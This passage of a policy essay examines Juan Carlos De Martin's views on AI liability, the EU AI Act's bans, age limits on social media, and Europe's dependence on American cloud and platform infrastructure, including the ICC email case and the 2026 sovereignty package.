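That example shows that De Martin's wish for states to control technology can conflict with his fear of surveillance. The design the two companies insisted on kept the record of people's contacts on their own phones instead of on a government server, and many privacy researchers wanted the same. If the governments had won, they would have held more data about their citizens, which is what De Martin fears from AI.

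### Who answers for the consequences

De Martin's first rule for AI is that whoever deploys these techniques is responsible for the consequences. He calls this common sense and says economic interests try to hide it behind a "smokescreen". Paraphrasing the economist Federico Caffè, he adds that there is a man with a surname and a nickname behind every technological development.

If a hospital buys software that misses a tumour, De Martin's wording seems to make the hospital responsible, but it could also mean the developer. EU law treats the two differently. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. An injured patient suing the developer will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts may presume the defect and the causal link when the technology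 makes proof excessively difficult. Claims against the hospital will still depend mostly on national law, which often requires proof of negligence.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the harm to an applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue when someone's fault led an AI system to cause harm, including discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU has therefore adopted De Martin's principle for developers whose products injure people, but has left liability for much other harm to the laws of its 27 member states.

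The principle could also be applied too strictly. A hospital that had to pay for every missed tumour, even when it had been careful, might choose not to use the software that De Martin welcomes.

His second rule is that ethics is not enough. Guidelines and self-regulation, he says, only slow down legislation. The EU's history gives him some support. In 2019 an expert group wrote ethics guidelines for the Commission, and one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, then complained of "ethics washing". He had helped draft a list of uses that should never be allowed, including lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring, and the group had weakened it under pressure from industry. But two years later the Commission proposed the AI Act, which drew on the same guidelines and banned some social scoring. It is hard to know whether a law would have come sooner without the guidelines. De Martin has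 also contributed to a document of this kind, as a member of the government task force whose White Paper the Nexa Center describes as the first Italian document with recommendations and guidelines for AI in public administration.

### Four bans and the AI Act

De Martin would forbid some uses of AI outright. In 2023 he said the European proposal had initially declared facial recognition in public places and social scoring "prohibited: full stop". He wanted the same prohibition for lethal autonomous weapons and for data collected in certain workplaces.

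The EU has never banned facial recognition outright. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned only live use by the police, with exceptions. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove the exceptions, but negotiators later restored them. Under the Act, police may scan faces live to look for missing people or trafficking victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first. The ban does not cover later use on recorded footage, which is subject only to a set of duties. This matters in Hungary, where attending a banned march is far from a serious crime, but the police can film it and identify people afterwards.

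He got most of what he wanted on social scoring. The proposal covered only public authorities, but the final text also covers companies. It bans scoring people on their behaviour or character when the score leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal, with conditions.

He got none of the rules he wanted on weapons, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU leaves national security to its member states, so a ban would have to come from national law or a treaty. The exclusion also lets intelligence services use AI for surveillance outside the Act. Both dangers De Martin named in 2025 therefore fall at least partly outside Europe's main law on AI.

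In the workplace, the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It allows software that hires people, assigns their tasks or monitors their performance, but classes it as high-risk, so the supplier must test and document it and the employer must tell staff about it. De Martin asked instead for a ban on collecting certain data. The GDPR and Italy's 1970 Workers' Statute, which restricts remote monitoring of employees, come closer to that than the AI Act does.

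The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, after companies complained that the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Workers monitored by software will therefore wait at least another year for most of the Act's protection.

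### Redesign or age limits

De Martin is more reluctant to support bans when they apply to children. The Nexa Center lists two of his columns for *il manifesto* on the subject, "Smartphones: change them before banning them", of 3 December 2024, and "Change social media instead of banning them for minors", of 17 December 2025. The first followed a petition by Italian educationalists for age limits on smartphones and social media, which L'Indipendente's *La petizione dei pedagogisti al governo* (2024) covered in September. The second came a week after Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from social media, as L'Indipendente's *Minori e social* (2026) reports. The change from "before" to "instead of" in the titles suggests his position hardened, though newspaper editors often write the headlines.

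He puts redesign first, apparently because he thinks the harm comes from the design. In interviews, he told Il Giorno that the smartphone is a machine "designed to create addiction", and he told Gravino that people cannot uninvent a technology but can change how it is made. If he is right, an age limit leaves the cause in place, because adults keep using the same product and children get it when they turn 16. The digital theorist Tony Sampson similarly argues in *Nationwide social media bans for children don't go far enough* that bans avoid the harder fight over infinite scroll, notifications and opaque algorithms.

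However, De Martin said in the Il Giorno interview that children should get a phone as late as possible, ideally not before the second year of middle school, when they are about 12. He also said that schools should limit or exclude phones.

Supporters of age limits share much of his diagnosis. Social Europe's *Australia Bans Kids Under 16 from Social Media* defends the Australian law, arguing that every society has a duty to protect its children from harmful addictions and that the companies aim to create addiction. Supporters of the Italian petition expected less bullying, isolation and exposure to abuse.

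A ban can also get everyone off a platform at once, which redesign and parental advice cannot. A child who stays off alone loses touch with friends who are on it, so each family gives in because the others have. Economists led by Leonardo Bursztyn measured this effect among American university students in 2023. The students wanted about 59 dollars to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it, but would have paid 28 dollars for everyone at their university, including themselves, to give it up.

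Age limits also have drawbacks. A platform can't tell who is under 16 without checking everyone's age, and the limits restrict speech. France's parliament passed a ban for under-15s, but the constitutional court struck it down as a violation of freedom of expression, and President Macron promised a new text, according to Il Post's *In Francia la legge per vietare i social ai minori*. An Italian bill on age checks was stuck in the Senate in February 2026, according to Lepore (2026), who compares the two countries in *Minori social-dipendenti, Francia e Italia corrono ai ripari*. In July De Martin forwarded to the Centro Nexa list a newsletter from European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, with a headline about the Commission backing bans.

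The Commission has also tried the approach De Martin favors. In February 2024 it opened an investigation of TikTok under the DSA. Two years later it reached the preliminary view that the app's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications were addictive by design and broke the law, but TikTok had not yet had to change anything.

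## Big Tech's control of infrastructure and Europe's dependence

EU laws on phones, platforms and AI regulate how companies run their systems. De Martin's more basic complaint is that Europe no longer controls the systems it depends on. He made it in an *il manifesto* column of 8 January 2025, published in English as *Europe has already surrendered its destiny to American tech*, and returned to it that December in the interview with TPI, quoted here in translation from Italian.

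### The three infrastructures

Citing the lessons of history, De Martin told TPI that any public or private body must keep control of three infrastructures: the systems that transmit information, those that store it and those that process it. Without full control, "including physical" control, it cannot be independent. He argued that European governments have given up that control in the past thirty years and now depend on large American companies. If one of these companies suddenly decided to turn off a "switch", vital services such as email could fail.

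A good historical example, though not one De Martin gave, is from August 1914, when Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables within hours of declaring war. Germany then had to send messages over lines the British could tap, and one message, offering Mexico an alliance, helped bring the United States into the war.

The evidence of Europe's dependence is strongest for storage and processing. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) puts European providers' share of the EU cloud market at 29% in 2017 and 15% in 2022, with no recovery since. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70%. De Martin also points to Apple and Google's duopoly in smartphone operating systems. The two companies set the terms for the software on almost every phone in Europe, including the apps citizens use to identify themselves to the state.

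His case is weaker for transmission, because European operators still run most national phone networks, although TIM sold its Italian fixed-line network in 2024 to a group led by KKR, an American investment firm. In the column, De Martin lists SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, only as a "potential" addition to Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Three days before the column, Bloomberg had reported that Italy was negotiating a 1.5-billion-euro contract with SpaceX for secure government communications. The government said it had signed nothing.

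The list leaves out chips, but a ministry with its own data centre would still use processors designed in America and mostly made in Taiwan. There is still some reason to worry about the cloud first, because a cloud service can stop within minutes, while a chip keeps working after its maker stops deliveries.

### A ministry's email

Suppose a ministry in Rome uses Microsoft's email service. Its messages travel over an Italian operator's cables to a Microsoft data centre, perhaps near Milan, where Microsoft's machines store them and its software checks passwords and filters spam. The data may never leave Italy, but Microsoft can suspend an account or cancel a licence from anywhere. De Martin's "physical control" must therefore mean more than having the building on Italian soil. If Microsoft cut off the ministry, a backup would save the old messages, but nobody there could send new ones until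 the ministry had set up another system.

The closest documented case is that of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions that prohibit American companies from providing services to Khan. On 16 May De Martin forwarded to the Nexa list an Associated Press report that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

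Microsoft (2025) replied that it had kept in contact with the court over Khan's "disconnection", and that it had never cut off the court itself. This leaves open who disconnected Khan. In February 2026 Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs that the court had made the decision, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record.

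Whoever disabled the account, Khan lost it because of an order from Washington, whereas De Martin had imagined a company deciding to turn off a service. The harm was also limited to individuals. By early 2026 the sanctions covered eleven people, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, and the court was still working. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar quoted there, expects that sanctions on the whole court, which Trump was reportedly considering, would "bring things to a halt". The court has announced that it is replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company, but it still uses Microsoft for other work.

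Companies can also cut off a customer on their own initiative. In September 2025 Microsoft's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. People who share De Martin's fear of surveillance may well approve of this decision, but Microsoft could also cut off customers they support.

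A European ministry is less at risk of being cut off than a court that the American government openly opposes. Milward told the MPs that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long, and saw little reason for the United States to cut off an ally. "They were threatening to invade Greenland," the committee's chair replied. A shutdown of a whole government still seems unlikely, given what Washington would lose in exports and trust, but a threat might be enough to win a concession, because no ministry can replace its email in a week.

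### Why he thinks Musk is a distraction

More than half of the January column is about Musk, whom many commentators were treating as an entirely new kind of figure. De Martin calls this "Muskian exceptionalism" and considers it a mistake. Bill Gates and George Soros have made their views known for decades, he writes, the Koch brothers finance election campaigns more discreetly, and Jeff Bezos owns *The Washington Post*. In his view, Musk is just more open than the others. He does find the press's attention to Musk's posts on X exceptional, since 87% of Italians do not use the platform and would otherwise never see them.

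He argues that getting rid of Musk would solve very little, because if Italy bought its satellite links from Amazon instead, it would depend on a less outspoken billionaire. The column's Italian title, as listed by the Nexa Center, ends with a phrase meaning that there is more than one master. That same month the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, took the opposite line in *Big tech, Donald Trump, and "techno-imperialism"*. It describes a conflict between "certain tech oligarchs and democratic governance" and asks Europeans not to treat it as one between Europe and the United States.

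De Martin probably underrates Musk. Musk had spent more than 250 million dollars on the 2024 American election, and within two weeks of the column he was leading a cost-cutting drive inside the federal government. He also has more personal control over SpaceX than any manager has over Microsoft, and he has restricted Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellites during the war. Still, that restriction mattered only because an army had come to rely on the satellites, which is the kind of dependence De Martin wants people to notice.

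### Companies with a state behind them

When TPI asked whether Big Tech is more powerful than governments, De Martin said the companies owe their power partly to being American. He said the United States, with its financial, media and military strength, stands "more or less directly" behind Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk. If the companies were Uzbek, Albanian or Italian, he said, they would have less power even with the same money and technology. But the American state also has power over them, and any president who wanted to could make their lives difficult.

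The Dutch company ASML is a good test of the first claim. It is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, has restricted what the company may sell to China. This European monopoly on an essential technology has not given ASML or the Netherlands the freedom of action that De Martin attributes to American companies.

Events soon after the interview also supported his argument. On 5 December 2025 the Commission had fined X 120 million euros under the DSA. On 23 December the United States imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

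The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a harder test of the second claim. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

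De Martin was right that the state can punish a company that defies it, though the California ruling shows that a president's power to do so has limits. The case does not fully fit his account of a state that supports its companies, since this company had tried to limit what the state could do. It should worry a European ministry, because a supplier that promises to resist Washington may not succeed.

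The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That is close to De Martin's argument about Europe. If the Pentagon doesn't trust an American supplier that can change a system after delivery, European governments have at least as much reason to worry about a foreign one.

### The limits of the DSA and DMA

De Martin is ambivalent about the EU's two platform laws, and did not tell TPI whether he shares fears that the DSA threatens free expression. ECFR, by contrast, wrote that Europe "does not have a free speech problem" for Musk or Zuckerberg to solve. De Martin's caution is consistent with his wider argument, since anyone who worries about a few companies shaping public opinion in opaque ways may also worry about officials doing it.

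Neither law gives Europe control of the three infrastructures. The DMA can make Apple accept rival app stores, which De Martin wanted, but Apple still owns the operating system. The DMA also covers cloud services, and the Commission opened investigations into two cloud providers in November 2025. By June 2026, however, it had not designated any cloud provider as a "gatekeeper", the status that triggers the law's duties.

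### What he knows and what he guesses about Europe's leaders

De Martin can point to market shares and contracts to show that Europe depends on American companies. His explanations of how this happened are conjectures, and he mostly presents them that way. In the column he writes that "perhaps" European leaders did not understand the strategic side of digital technology, were tempted by short-term savings, let their own resources decline and then resigned themselves to American protection. He suggested to TPI that incompetence played some part, especially in earlier years, and that Americans had perhaps co-opted European elites. He also mentioned the French historian Emmanuel Todd's hypothesis that these elites can probably be blackmailed.

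The ICC's experience provides some evidence for the savings explanation. Herman von Hebel, who became the court's registrar in 2013, told Justice Info that member states insisted on "zero growth" in its budget and that nobody then discussed the nationality of its technology suppliers. De Martin leaves out a simpler explanation, which is that the American services were good. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* argues that dependence on American software "has not worked so badly", because it gave Europeans Maps, Gmail and Search.

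De Martin's only named example of co-optation is John Elkann, the heir to the Agnelli industrial dynasty, who joined Meta's board in January 2025. But Elkann is a businessman and did not choose any ministry's email provider. De Martin offers no evidence for blackmail. American intelligence did monitor Angela Merkel's phone, as the press reported in 2013, but this does not show that it used the information to win cloud contracts.

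Italian leaders also paid some attention to the issue. In 2022 Italy set up a national cloud company for sensitive public data, owned by the telecoms company TIM, the defence group Leonardo and two state-controlled bodies. The company also offers services built on American clouds, which suggests that the government saw the danger but still found American products hard to do without.

### His remedies

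De Martin told TPI that Europe needs rules that protect people "upstream" and more investment in research, development and education. He also called for an end to thirty years of austerity, falling wages and low public and private investment. The EU spends about 2.2% of its GDP on research and development, Italy about 1.4% and the United States about 3.4%. To reach the EU average, Italy would have to spend close to 20 billion euros more a year.

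Research money alone may not be enough. Europe already has excellent researchers, and American companies hire many of them. A new cloud company also needs customers. Most advocates of digital sovereignty want to use public procurement to provide them, but De Martin did not mention it.

De Martin would also change Europe's foreign policy. He said that the five centuries in which Westerners colonised and plundered the rest of the world are over, and that Europe is now a small, ageing, still prosperous region without raw materials. He thinks its leaders are playing at being a "steel porcupine" by investing in arms. He would rather they sought peaceful cooperation with the rest of the world and offered culture, research and high technology for peaceful purposes in exchange for what Europe needs.

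Europe also depends on China for minerals. De Martin said that Western countries began leaving the dirty, costly work of extracting and refining them to China about fifty years ago, a profitable but short-sighted choice, while Beijing patiently built up expertise. China now processes about 90% of the world's rare earths. The EU aims, by 2030, to process 40% of the strategic raw materials it uses. De Martin thinks Europe can close the gap in the medium to long term with strategy, persistence and money. Until then, good relations with Beijing would make a cut-off less likely, but Europe would still depend on Beijing's goodwill, and he already objects to its dependence on Washington's.

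De Martin's wish for peaceful technology is also hard to fulfil because American technology developed with military money. Francesca Bria, an Italian innovation economist whose work he recommends, writes that Pentagon procurement acted as venture capital "at a continental scale". A civilian programme could do the same job, but it would need funding at a time when defence budgets are growing.

### Whether Europe should rebuild the stack

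Bria leads the EuroStack project, a plan for Europe to develop its own chips, networks, cloud services, software and AI, the layers that technologists call "the stack". The American theorist Benjamin Bratton, whose book *The Stack* partly inspired the plan, attacked it in September 2025 in *Is European AI A Lost Cause?* He argues that Europe should have built this stack fifteen years ago, and that the plan treats AI as a final layer, whereas future systems will be built around it. He blames regulation and a "Critique Industry" of intellectuals for driving talent away, and wants Europe to concentrate on getting AI into wide use, not only on building new infrastructure.

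Bratton compares this with Germany's rejection of nuclear power, which left the country more dependent on Russian gas and let Moscow use its pipelines for political pressure. The comparison is a fair warning against rejecting a technology out of fear. It also supports De Martin's case, because Germany used a cheap import very widely while Russia controlled the supply.

De Martin sent Bria's reply to the Nexa list, calling it an "excellent article" and noting that she is a trustee of the centre. In *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, Bria blames three decades of austerity, limits on state aid and the rejection of industrial policy, while Washington subsidised Silicon Valley. She argues that wide use without control of the infrastructure is "the efficient distribution of dependency". She denies wanting self-sufficiency and looks for partners in India, Brazil, Japan and elsewhere, which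 is close to De Martin's idea of cooperation beyond the West. She also concedes that Mistral, Europe's leading AI start-up, still relies on Nvidia's chips and American clouds.

Silicon Continent sides with Bratton, arguing from economic history that Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by adopting foreign technology, while Latin American countries lost decades trying to replace imports. But Taiwan's government also provided nearly half the initial capital of TSMC, now the world's leading chipmaker. Taiwan both imported technology and built its own capacity, so Europe does not have to choose between Bratton's advice and Bria's.

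De Martin has not said how much of the stack Europe should rebuild. Taken literally, his demand for "full control" of three infrastructures goes further than Bria's plan, which allows for some dependence on partners. ECFR's *Get over your X* proposes a more modest standard of "just enough" capacity in key areas to escape dependence. By that standard, the ministry might be able to keep using Microsoft's email if it had a European system ready to take over.

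The cost of European digital sovereignty depends heavily on the goal. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *EuroStack*, led by Bria, estimates about 300 billion euros over roughly a decade. *Digital sovereignty*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, puts the minimum for matching American cloud and AI capabilities at 500 billion. The same think tank's total of 3.6 trillion over ten years, cited in ITIF's *Pursuing digital sovereignty could cost Europe estimated trillions over 10 years* (2026), also includes chip factories, skilled workers and lost opportunities. That is about 2% of the EU's output each year, which would be a reason not to copy everything, but it is of little use for estimating the price of a backup for essential public services.

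### What the EU proposed in 2026

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented a "technological sovereignty package". According to the Commission's press release, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technology that keeps its hospitals running. De Martin had been making much the same argument for years.

The package includes the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity, now about 12 gigawatts according to the Belfer Center (2026), and to raise European cloud providers' market share to 30% by 2035, as Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports. That would return them to roughly their 2017 share. More capacity would not necessarily give Europe more control, since an American company can own a data centre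 in Europe.

Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists 200 billion euros for data centres and 100 billion for cloud and AI, but the money is far from certain because these are mostly targets that depend on private investors. The proposed EU competitiveness fund would devote about 55 billion to digital technology, according to CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025).

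The act would create four levels of protection for public bodies. According to RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, the first requires data to stay in a given place, the second adds audits and safeguards against foreign control, the third excludes foreign control and the fourth requires full European development and control. Governments would decide which level each service needs.

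The ministry's email could therefore stay with Microsoft in Milan if Rome judged one of the lower levels sufficient. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) put about 70% of public-sector activities at the first level and think the second leaves room for American companies. They conclude that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. By contrast, an American-based industry association complains that the proposal discriminates against foreign companies (Peters 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*).

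In November, members of the European Parliament backed the aim of reducing dependence on foreign clouds, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Parliament and the member states can still amend the proposal. Only the third and fourth levels come close to the control De Martin asks for.
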